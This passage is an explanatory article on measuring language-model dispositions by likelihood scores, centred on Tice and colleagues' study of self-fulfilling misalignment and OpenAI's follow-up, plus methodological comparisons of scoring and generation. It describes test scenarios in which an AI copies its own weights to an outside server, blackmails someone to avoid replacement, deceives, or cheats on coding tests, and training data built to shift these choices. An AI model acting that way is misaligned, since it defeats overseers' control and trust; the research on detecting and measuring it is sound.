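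A large s doesn't show why the user's opinion affects the model's answer. A base model may have learned that an "Assistant" flatters people, or that whoever replies to a friendly introduction usually shares its opinions. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post expected base models to agree on prompts that resemble websites where people agree and to disagree on others. An experimenter could keep Alice's biography and replace the assistant with a reviewer who has just rejected her paper. If s falls to zero or turns negative, the original score reflected how the model expects the assistant character to behave. If s stays the same whoever replies, the model has a more general tendency to agree with opinions already in the text.

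## What did these scores show in models pretrained on text about AI behaviour?

If a base model answers as it expects the character in the prompt to answer, its answers for an AI character should depend on how its pretraining text portrays AIs. Tice and colleagues tested whether stories about misbehaving AIs can make a model misbehave, an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained models from scratch on different text about AI and compared how often each chose a misaligned action over an aligned one.

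### The models and the questions

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a stage called midtraining. The midtraining data included the billion tokens of multiple-choice material that taught the models the test format.

The four main models differ in the text about AI they were trained on. The unfiltered model was trained on whatever the web text contained. For the filtered model, Tice and colleagues used a list of words and names to find most documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents show an AI in a difficult situation taking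 the aligned action and explain why, while the other's show it taking the misaligned action.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 4,174 test questions from published material on AI risk. The 2,671 "article" questions come from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and the scenario *AI 2027*, and the 1,503 "textbook" questions come from an introduction to AI safety. In one question, the AI finds a flaw that would let it copy its own weights to an outside server, and can either use it or report it.

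Every prompt tells the model that it is an AI, and the model's choice is whichever of the two answer letters it gives the higher probability. Tice and colleagues state this rule for a separate set of personality questions, and the main prompts end in the same way. The misaligned-choice rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. It equals 100% minus the preference rate for the aligned action.

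| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned documents throughout training | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned documents throughout training | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% |
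| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The extra models in the last four rows were given about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents late in training, roughly a tenth of the amount given to the models in the two rows above. The late documents changed the rates more than the larger amount spread over the whole of training did.

### How close 45% is to guessing

A model that ignored the scenarios would choose the misaligned action half the time, because each action appears equally often as A and as B. The unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% of the model that read misaligned documents throughout are both close to that. Suppose a model guesses on a share g of the questions and chooses the misaligned action on a share m of the rest. Then

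misaligned-choice rate = g / 2 + (1 − g) × m.

A rate of 45% could come from a model that never guesses and chooses the misaligned action on 45% of questions, or from one that guesses on 90% of them and chooses the aligned action on the rest.

The formula does put a ceiling on guessing. Since m lies between 0 and 1, g can be at most twice the rate or twice the gap between the rate and 100%, whichever is smaller. For the article questions, the ceiling is 89% for the unfiltered model and 98% for the model that read misaligned documents throughout, so these figures are weak evidence of what the two models lean towards. The ceiling is 18% for the model that read aligned documents throughout, so it must have followed the content of at least 82% of the questions. The fall from 45% to 9% is therefore solid evidence that the documents changed its answers.

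The rise from 45% to 51% is much weaker evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment than the scores of 67% and 74% from the models trained on misaligned documents late in training. A model that lost a slight lean towards the aligned action and began guessing every time would show the same rise, but guessing would not produce 67% or 74%.

Ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain the rates near 50%. The far more capable GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action on fewer than 1% of the questions when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and on 99% when prompted to answer as a misaligned AI. A capable model can therefore tell the two actions apart, but a model with 6.9 billion parameters may not be able to. After further training, the unfiltered model got only 66% right on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical common sense, and the model trained on aligned documents throughout got 55%.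 The second model was much better at finding the aligned action than at answering PIQA questions, which suggests that the aligned actions were easy to recognise after training on the documents.

### Filtering and the personality questions

Filtering lowered the rate from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook ones. Both rates moved further from 50%, so extra guessing can't explain the drops. But filtering removed more than stories about AI. Tice and colleagues designed the word list to miss as little as possible, and it also caught many documents about science, software and the military. A model trained on little text about AIs may also fall back on how people in general ought to behave, and Liga and colleagues found that base models lean towards well-regarded conduct.

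The personality questions come from TRAIT, a set of about 8,000 items, some of which measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One asks the AI whether it's acceptable to destroy somebody's business in revenge. Two of the four options, hacking the business and spreading rumours about it, are scored as psychopathic, and the other two as non-psychopathic. Random answers would again score 50%.

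These items are useful because nobody wrote training documents to match them. The model pretrained on aligned documents gave fewer Machiavellian and psychopathic answers than the unfiltered model or the one pretrained on misaligned documents. The models hardly differed on the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, and Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality. Later training removed most of the differences in the dark traits.

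The filtered model gave more dark answers than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think it probably had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. If so, the higher score isn't evidence of a worse character. A reader who ignored the 50% baseline would conclude that filtering had made the model both better behaved and more psychopathic.

The personality test also shows that the rule for turning probabilities into a choice can matter. The program picks the single most probable letter, so it can choose one kind of answer when the other kind has more probability split across two options. Suppose the two psychopathic options get 0.35 and 0.10, and the two harmless ones get 0.30 and 0.25. The program picks a psychopathic option, although the harmless options total 0.55. Adding up the probabilities for each kind of answer before comparing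 them avoids this.

### Training documents written for the test

Language models wrote the synthetic documents from the test's own questions. For each article question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. They were given the question, the action taken and the action rejected, and were told not to repeat the options word for word. The training data therefore included thousands of accounts of what an AI did in a situation like the one in each article question, in forms such as news reports, textbook chapters and film synopses.

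Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so these questions test whether the models had merely learned the answers to particular scenarios. The aligned documents lowered the rate on them from 40% to 6%, a slightly larger proportional drop than on the article questions, which rules out memorisation of scenarios as the main explanation. The misaligned documents had no effect on the textbook questions when they were spread throughout training, but raised the rate by 20 to 28 points when they came late in training.

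The textbook questions are still similar to the article questions, because the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on many of the same themes. In the examples that Tice and colleagues print, the aligned action is very often to report something to human overseers "even though" this has some drawback, while the misaligned action comes with an excuse beginning with "since" or "reasoning that". A model could learn to favour the option in which the AI reports a problem, and would then do well on both sets. That tendency would be real and welcome, but much narrower than alignment.

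Results from two other sets of documents support this reading. One set retold classic stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind and loyal AI added. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a newly invented token. Both did much worse than the documents based on the test scenarios, and Tice and colleagues suggest that resemblance to the test may be the main reason. They also point out that much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may not apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice.

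### What the error bars cover

Tice and colleagues give the unfiltered model's rate on the article questions as 44.7%, plus or minus 2 points. The 2 points are the standard error of the rates from the eight prompt versions, so they estimate how much the average might change if the prompt were phrased differently. This is probably an underestimate, because the four phrasings differ only slightly, mainly in whether the word "Options:" appears and where the instruction to answer with one letter goes.

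The error bars don't account for the choice of questions. The rate would have been different if Claude had written a different 2,671 questions from the same articles, or if the researchers had picked different articles. If the questions were independent, the standard error from this source would be about 1 point, but they come from only 136 documents, or about 20 per document, and questions based on the same essay tend to cover the same concerns. The 1,503 textbook questions come from ten chapters, or about 150 per chapter.

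Survey statisticians handle this by working out how many independent questions the clustered ones are worth. With n questions in groups of k,

effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between a model's answers to two questions from the same group. Suppose ρ is 0.1, a value invented for illustration. The 2,671 article questions are then worth about 930 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.6 points. The 1,503 textbook questions are worth only about 94, and the standard error is about 5 points, against a published 2. A 95% interval for the unfiltered model's rate on the textbook questions would run from about 30% to 50%, which includes guessing.

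The comparison between two models is more reliable, because both answer the same questions and a hard question is often hard for both. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in the difference is a clustered bootstrap. The researcher draws 136 documents at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, keeps all the questions from each document drawn, and records the difference between the two models' rates on that set. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval. With only ten textbook chapters, the interval would be rough, but a fall from 40% to 6% is far too large for the choice of chapters to explain.

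### Margins, controls and repeated runs

A rate also doesn't show how strongly a model prefers its choices. The table shows three invented models that all choose the misaligned action on 45% of the questions. The margin is the log-odds of the aligned action, averaged over both orders of the options.

| Model | Margin on 55% of questions | Margin on the other 45% | Misaligned-choice rate | Mean margin |
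|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | −0.1 | 45% | 0.01 |
| Second | 3.0 | −3.0 | 45% | 0.30 |
| Third | 3.0 | −0.1 | 45% | 1.61 |

The first model gives the two completions nearly equal probability on every question. If a change in training lowered all its margins by 0.2 nats, its rate would rise from 45% to 100%. The same change would not affect the second and third models' rates. A small change in probability can therefore cause a large change in rate. Reporting the mean margin beside the rate shows when this has happened, and a histogram of the margins is better still. Tice and colleagues have released their models and questions, so other researchers can calculate the margins.

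Averaging the margin over both orders also corrects for order bias, which moves the rate towards 50% and was largest in the unfiltered baseline model.

Plain questions can check whether a model can use the letters. Running the same scenarios with a human employee in place of the AI would test whether the documents changed the model's picture of AIs or its preference for a certain kind of answer. If the aligned documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices equally for the human, the change would have little to do with AI. The stories about the invented being come closest to such a control. When the prompt told the model that it was this being, it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. But that model was also trained on filtered text, and filtering alone lowered the rate by 14 points in the main experiment, so the stories may not have caused the difference.

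The remaining source of uncertainty is training itself. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. Two models trained on the same text with a different random start or document order would not get identical rates, and one run of each kind can't show how much they would differ. The researchers cite other work that found training fairly stable across random starts, but some of their own results are hard to explain. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same. It also ended up less misaligned than models trained on a tenth as many. If two runs on the same text can differ by 5 points, the rise from 45% to 51% may be due to chance, but the fall to 9% is still a large effect.

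Repeating only the last stage of training takes far less compute than repeating all of it. The models trained on synthetic documents after midtraining needed only another billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total. A researcher could start from the same finished model and repeat that stage ten times with different samples of documents. The spread in scores would give the late results an error bar, though it would not include differences from earlier training.

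### OpenAI's follow-up

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then had the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the documents' effect. The three models ended up about equally capable.

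On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on aligned documents was the most aligned and the one trained on misaligned documents was the least, as expected. The gaps between models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models were also far more aligned than those in the original study.

The models did not keep this order on other tests. OpenAI ran seven sets of chat tests, including conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned-document model did better on the blackmail scenario, and the misaligned-document model did better on a set of moral trade-offs in fields such as health and law. Both did at least as well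 as the model trained on neither. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can only pass by cheating, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to a model, which could then learn good behaviour more efficiently from later training. It also lists reasons the documents might have failed here, including that 340 million tokens may be too few and that midtraining may be too late. The documents might also have made the models better at noticing tests without making them more aligned.

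The result has limited bearing on likelihood scores. These models reasoned before they answered, so their choices are not comparisons of letter probabilities, and a long stage of reinforcement learning separates them from the base models that likelihood scores describe. The same finished models took all the tests, so the follow-up shows that a gap on these questions can exist without a matching gap in chat or agent behaviour. It doesn't show that the scores of Tice and colleagues were wrong about their base models. A researcher who sees a lower rate on the questions has some reason to expect better answers to similar questions, but little reason so far to expect better behaviour elsewhere.

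Tice and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether these scores track a model's wider behaviour. They fine-tuned their finished models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated areas, and the models then chose misaligned answers substantially more often. The scores therefore reflect at least one broad change in behaviour. But the models trained on aligned documents, which had chosen misaligned answers least often before this fine-tuning, gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about as often as the others afterwards.

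The base models' scores only partly predicted their scores after ordinary later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on about two million example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse replies. When told "You are an AI assistant", the model that had read aligned documents throughout still had the lowest misalignment rate of the main four, at 12%. The model that had read misaligned documents throughout had started out worse than the unfiltered model but was now better, having fallen from 51% to 27% while the unfiltered model fell only from 45% to 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to remove. The models that had read misaligned documents late showed no such benefit and stayed above the unfiltered model, at about 47%.

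## Do models generate what they score as more likely?

Researchers who compare two written completions usually want to know what the model would write on its own. In the simplest case, where the completion is a single next word, its score is exactly the probability that the model would write it. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) discusses a test that gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities of male and female next words. If a researcher instead sampled the next word thousands of times, the proportions of male and female words would approach the same totals.

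When the answer is a single token, what models write also agrees closely in practice with what they score as more likely. Marcuzzo and colleagues point out that at temperature 0 a model always writes its most probable token, so the letter it writes is the one with the highest score. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the ratings that models wrote at temperature 0 with the average of all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The two correlated at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. Part of the remaining gap arises because the most probable rating can differ from the average. For example, a model that gives the ratings 5, 3 and 1 probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 writes "5", but its average is 3.3.

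Most disposition tests are further from this simple case. Their completions are several tokens long, the two candidates leave out most of what the model could write, and people rarely sample from the model's unaltered probabilities.

### Three ways the two can diverge

A model can score an acceptable completion above an unacceptable one and still usually generate a kind of reply that the test leaves out, because the test compares only two candidates. Suppose that after the prompt about the failed backup, a model assigns a probability of 0.12 to admissions of any wording, 0.03 to concealment and 0.55 to replies in which the assistant promises to look into it. The model favours admission over concealment by 4 to 1, but a hundred samples would contain about 55 promises and only about 12 admissions.

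**The score conditions on a prefix the model might never write.** Suppose a backup has failed, and both completions in a pair start with "I must report that the backup", followed by "failed" or "finished". That opening usually precedes bad news, so the model gives "failed" 0.6 and "finished" 0.1, and the test records a 6 to 1 preference for honesty. But the model would use that opening in only about one in 100,000 samples. It would usually start with "Yes, the backup" and then give "finished" 0.7 and "failed" 0.05, so it would lie much more often than it told the truth. The margin doesn't show how rare the scored opening is, because both completions share it and its probability cancels.

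**Decoding changes the distribution.** Decoding turns probabilities into text. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Suppose the next word after "the assistant said that it had" is "finished" with probability 0.40, or one of three honest words with a combined probability of 0.60: "failed" (0.25), "stopped" (0.20) and "crashed" (0.15).

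| Decoding | "finished" | Honest words |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 56% | 44% |
| Two most probable words only | 62% | 38% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row, but it is mostly honest in the first and always dishonest in the last.

Decoding at temperature 0 can also miss the completion with the highest score, because it picks one token at a time. If "hid" has probability 0.6 and "it" then has 0.5, "hid it" scores 0.30. If "admitted" has 0.4 and "it" then has 0.9, "admitted it" scores 0.36. The model writes "hid" first, even though "admitted it" has the higher score.

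Sampling at higher temperatures produces some texts that the model scores lower. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) includes an experiment in which sampling yields a false answer although the model gives the true one a higher probability. If the true answer has probability 0.8 and the false one 0.2, one sample in five is false on average, and a researcher who kept only the false samples could collect any number of them from a model that scores the true answer higher.

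### Probable text that models rarely write

A completion can also score higher than almost anything the model would produce. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a log-probability of −51.1. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of −67.3, which makes it about ten million times less likely. But 100 tosses are far more likely to give 60 heads than 100, because there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100.

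Text works in a similar way. A stock phrase or a repeated sentence can have a very high probability per token, while the model's samples are mostly ordinary sentences that each contain a few surprising words. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses this in a test of diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. Researchers often judge such models by the probability that a separate model assigns to their text. The paper applies this measure, along with a measure of word variety, to simple untrained procedures that produce ungrammatical word lists or repeating loops. The procedures match or beat the trained models on both measures, even though the trained models write fluent English.

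This favours stock denials over specific confessions in a disposition pair, as surface form competition does. Beam search, a decoding method that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable, makes models more likely to generate the same predictable text.

### Errors that the translation models did not make

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, asked whether minimal pairs could appear to support claims that are almost certainly false. They invented two such claims about systems that translate English into German. One is that the systems constantly replace proper nouns and terms with the vague noun "Ding" ("thing"). The other is that they use the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, a mistake some German speakers make when trying to sound correct. Both errors are very rare in real machine translations.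 For comparison, they also tested two errors that such systems do make, dropping the negating prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

For each claim, they built pairs by taking correct human translations and introducing the error into a copy of each. They tested large models and small "distilled" ones, which had learned from the large models' translations instead of human ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the correct translation had the higher mean score per token. The "machine" columns use pairs built from machine translations.

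| Error | Large, human | Large, machine | Distilled, human | Distilled, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" (implausible) | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Genitive (implausible) | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Dropped "un-" | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

The distilled models' translations did not show the pattern of case errors that their scores on the human-written pairs suggested. On those pairs, they preferred the wrong case about 9% of the time, which would imply that they sometimes make this mistake, and more often than the large models do.

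In one example, the English source says that a committee wanted to vote on an appointment. The human translator used "Gremium" for the committee and "Personalie" for the appointment, which is fluent but unusual, and the sentence scored −3.61 per token under a distilled model. Replacing "Personalie" with "Ding" ("thing") raised the score to −2.34, so the pair counted as an error. The model's own translation used "Ausschuss" and "Ernennung" and scored −0.09, so the comparison between "Personalie" and "Ding" would never have come up when the model was generating.

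Vamvas and Sennrich measure how far a test set is from what a model would write. They take the score of the model's own translation, subtract the score of whichever member of the pair the model scores higher, and average over the set. For the distilled models on the "Ding" pairs, this distance was 2.5 with human translations and 0.7 with machine translations. They warn that the measure is better for comparing test sets on one model than for comparing models, since scores from different models aren't on the same scale.

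To fix this, Vamvas and Sennrich build the pairs from machine-written text. They translated the sources again with four commercial systems and introduced the same errors. The false findings nearly disappeared, while the missing clauses, which are a real problem, still showed up. But the genitive set shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635, partly because machine translations often avoid the prepositions in question. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this because they want the test to match what the systems write. A safety researcher might object that the unusual cases that drop out may be the ones that matter.

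The remedy also needs care when applied to dispositions. A researcher could sample replies from a base model and edit a word or two to reverse their meaning, but a sampled reply will usually outscore an edited version of itself. If every sample is honest and every edit dishonest, the test will find a preference for honesty almost automatically. To avoid this, the researcher would have to start some pairs from dishonest samples, in proportion to how often they occur. It is also unclear how much the problem affects base models, which learn mostly from human text and so resemble the large translation models more than the distilled ones.

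### Right on every verb, or right on the likely ones

A model might also behave well on the words it tends to use and badly on the rest. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, separate these for subject-verb agreement. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. A test that uses only "to be" scores the model 100%. Giving both verbs equal weight yields 50%, because the model prefers the wrong form of "exist". The chance that a sampled verb is correct is 0.6 + 0.1, or 70%. In general, for verbs v with a correct and an incorrect form,

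model-weighted score = Σ P(correct form of v) / Σ [P(correct form of v) + P(incorrect form of v)].

Newman and colleagues compiled a list of 3,562 verbs and used those that each model's tokeniser keeps whole, which left 1,265 for GPT-2. These are some of GPT-2's results, where 1 is perfect:

| Sentences | Few verbs chosen by hand | Many verbs, equal weight | Many verbs, model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
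| Simple agreement | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Agreement inside a reported clause | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| BLiMP | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Testing GPT-2 on hand-picked verbs overstates how well it handles verbs in general. In the second row, it also understates how well GPT-2 handles the verbs it would write itself. Newman and colleagues caution that the last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because it is a share of probability and the others are based on counts of right and wrong answers. GPT-2 also unfairly loses some credit for completions that could be grammatical, such as "The officer experience", which could be the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming".

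Truncation widened the gap. In one construction, verbs sampled from BERT's whole distribution were correct 91% of the time, compared with 97% for verbs sampled from the top 60%. On verbs in the bottom 0.001% of the distribution, BERT scored the correct form higher less than 80% of the time. These models are old, and *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests newer ones, including Llama 3.1, on pairs that control for word rarity.

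A disposition test can be weighted in the same way. Suppose a model gives the honest reply a higher probability in eight of ten pairs, so its preference rate is 80%. The other two pairs contain the phrases the model uses most and hold 90% of the total probability across all ten pairs. If the honest replies get 30% of the probability in those two pairs and 90% in the other eight, the model-weighted rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%. Neither rate measures how unlikely both replies in a pair are.

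### Template tests and bedtime stories

Lum and colleagues compared short template tests of gender bias with longer writing in seven instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM. The template tests read next-word probabilities, as in the "accountant is" example, or asked whom a pronoun refers to in a sentence about two workers. For the longer tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to work in a given occupation, a profile of someone in that occupation, and a paragraph for people learning English. They tested 40 occupations with 30 or 64 samples each, and a program classified each text by whether most of its gendered pronouns were male or female.

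The study used three measures of bias: how far a model departs from an even split between men and women, how far it leans towards men overall, and how closely it follows occupational stereotypes. Of the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters looked least biased on all three template tests. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and writing task, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random.

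Three models per family provide little evidence for claiming that there is no relationship. Sampling noise is a smaller concern because averaging over 40 occupations removes most of it, though it could still reorder models with similar scores. The writing tasks also disagreed with each other. A model could look fair in stories and biased in profiles, so a template test that predicted one result would have failed to predict the other. The template tests and writing tasks differ in subject matter as well as method, so the study can't show how much of their disagreement comes from measuring probabilities instead of text.

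### Misgendering measured both ways

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, make a closer comparison by running both methods on the same items. They ask whether a model uses the wrong pronouns for a person, and cover "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun. They use three existing datasets:

| Dataset | How the item gives the pronouns | Original method |
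|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | States them beside a name, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs" | Probability |
| RUFF | Uses one in a sentence about an occupation, without a name | Probability |
| TANGO | Uses one in a sentence about a person | Generation |

The first two datasets ask the model to fill a blank in a template. Subramonian and colleagues turned them into generation tests by cutting the text off before the blank and letting the model continue. In a second version, they filled in the right pronoun and let the model continue after the full sentence. They turned TANGO from a generation test into a probability comparison. They shortened the model's own continuation until it contained only one pronoun, rewrote it with each of the four pronouns, and compared the probabilities. Their rewriting program can leave a verb in the wrong form, as in "he cries and hug", which would unfairly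 lower a pronoun's score.

The experiment tested six models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families. Judging by their version names, all six appear to be base models. Each model wrote five 50-token continuations per item, using nucleus sampling limited to the 50 most probable tokens at each step. The experiment did not use beam search because it often produced highly repetitive text. A program judged each continuation by its first pronoun and counted continuations with no pronoun as correct.

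The two methods gave different verdicts on 20.2% of all items and on 24.2% of items with "xe". The correlation between their verdicts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, varied greatly by dataset. On MISGENDERED, correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, and all but one were within 0.08 of zero. They were similarly low on RUFF for most pronouns, with a maximum of 0.24 when the model continued from just before the blank. On TANGO they were higher, from 0.40 to 0.76.

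A disagreement rate of 20% is compatible with correlations near zero when most verdicts are "correct". Two unrelated tests that each gave that verdict 89% of the time would also disagree on about 20% of items. The correlations are also limited because they use only the first of the five continuations. If a model misgenders people in a random tenth of its samples, no score can predict which samples those will be.

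TANGO probably did better because its templates came from the model's own text, as Vamvas and Sennrich recommend. That also makes the two results partly dependent on each other, as Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that the models are unlikely to generate the templates in the other two datasets.

They also derive a lower bound on disagreement for the case in which the model's next word is a pronoun and it samples at temperature 1 without truncation:

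minimum disagreement = 1 − (probability of the likeliest pronoun) / (total probability of all the pronouns).

Suppose a model gives "they" 0.30, "he" 0.15, "she" 0.14 and "xe" 0.01. The total is 0.60, so the minimum disagreement is 1 − 0.30/0.60 = 50%, which occurs when the test picks "they". The template's later words can increase the disagreement, because the test scores the whole sentence but the model generates the pronoun before those words. If they make "he" the best-scoring choice, the disagreement rises to 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 75%. The formula gives the rate at which the two pronouns differ, and the verdicts could still match if the test picked one wrong pronoun and the model generated another.

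Much of this disagreement comes from recording only which option is most likely. The same four probabilities would correctly predict that the model will write "they" in half of the samples that start with a pronoun. Researchers who want to forecast behaviour should therefore report the probabilities as well as the most likely option.

Two authors annotated 2,400 continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF and found problems that neither automatic method could catch. They agreed on the pronoun label for 96% of a shared sample of 200. The program's labels often differed from theirs. It missed wrong pronouns that appeared later in the text and flagged pronouns that referred to someone else or to "things". Models frequently avoided pronouns altogether by repeating the name or occupation, especially Llama 3.1 70B with "xe". One continuation was only a list of numbers, which counts as correct because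 it has no pronouns. Other continuations misgendered people without using a wrong pronoun, such as one that called a person with he/him pronouns a girl.

An honesty test would have the same problem, because a model can mislead by changing the subject or leaving something out. A pair of completions can measure this only if its author thought to include it, and an automatic judge of the generated text may miss it too.

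### When scores are the better evidence

Generated answers depend on choices that have little to do with the model, so they aren't necessarily right when the two methods disagree. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues compared the methods in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) by telling an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for example, a woman, a refugee or a human, and then giving it multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy varied less with likelihood scoring, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 compared with 0.020 for generated answers. They attribute the difference to noise in generation. The smaller variation doesn't show that likelihood scoring is more accurate, because a method that ignored the personas would also give stable results.

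*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) finds a similar difference with longer text. It compares four fine-tuned models by the probability they gave to human-written replies and by how closely their own replies matched the human ones. The probabilities separated every pair of models. The measures of how closely replies matched separated all pairs but one, and the two models in that pair had the largest likelihood gap among the small models. The generated replies depended on a 256-token limit and a repetition penalty, which do not affect the likelihood scores. The paper concludes that neither kind of measure can replace the other, based on four models and one test set.

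The advantage of likelihood ranking over prompting may shrink as models grow. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy improves only slowly with size when the model ranks written statements by likelihood. Accuracy improves much faster when the model is prompted for an answer, and prompting soon overtakes ranking. With instruction tuning, it does so at smaller sizes.

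Scores can also test knowledge that would never show up in a model's usual output. Hu and colleagues included deliberately implausible sentences in their grammar tests for this reason. A researcher can likewise use a base model to score possible continuations of a story about an AI that discovers it can copy its own weights, even if the model would almost never begin that story itself.

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend human-written pairs for this purpose. A pair unlike the model's own text is a poor guide to what the model writes unprompted, but it does test how the model handles unfamiliar text. Deployed models constantly continue text they didn't write, such as users' messages, web pages and the output of other programs. If a user pastes in "I must report that the backup", the probabilities after that opening determine how the model continues.

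Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing the method that matches how people will use the model. Some systems use a language model only to rank existing texts, for example to choose among possible transcriptions of a recording, so the model's scores directly determine what those systems do.

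## Do models assert what they score as more likely?

A researcher can also ask the model about replies instead of scoring or sampling them. In the backup story, scoring compares the probabilities of "failed" and "finished" after the words "the assistant said that it had". To ask, the researcher adds a question, such as whether it is true that the backup finished, whether it is acceptable for the assistant to say so, or which of the two replies is better. The researcher then reads the model's answer, often by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

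The answers can differ from each other and from the score. The score measures how likely a character is to say something, while the answers are judgments of what the character says. Similarly, a base model can call a lie wrong and still assign a high probability to a character telling it.

### Questions about grammar

Most of the evidence comes from grammar, where linguists' labels can be used to check both likelihood comparisons and prompting. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, ran four tests on six models. In the first, the model predicted the last word of a sentence. In the second, it chose the more plausible of two words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the". The other two tests used minimal pairs from grammar tests, with prompts that showed the sentences one at a time in one test and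 together in the other.

For each item, Hu and Levy measured the probabilities directly and then asked about the same text in three differently worded prompts. For example, the direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A prompt might quote the same fragment, followed by a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give each word the same probability with both methods.

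Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Item by item, the model's answers to prompts also matched the direct scores less closely as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy show the size of the English gaps only in charts. The one pair of figures they print comes from a small follow-up in Mandarin with GPT-3.5, where prompting did better than direct scoring when the model had to choose between two sentences (80% correct versus 60%). They suggest that the prompts helped by giving the model some Chinese to read before the test sentence.

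Part of the English gap comes from the study's design. When a prompt showed one sentence, the model had to answer "Yes" to the good sentence and "No" to the bad one for full credit, while direct scoring only required ranking the two. Judging unpaired sentences is harder, as the AUC results for grammar showed. Every model that did better than chance gave better answers when the prompt showed both sentences. Only one of the six models, OpenAI's text-curie-001, is close to a base model, so the study is stronger evidence of a difference between the two methods than of poor answers from base models in particular.

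### Can a model report its own probabilities?

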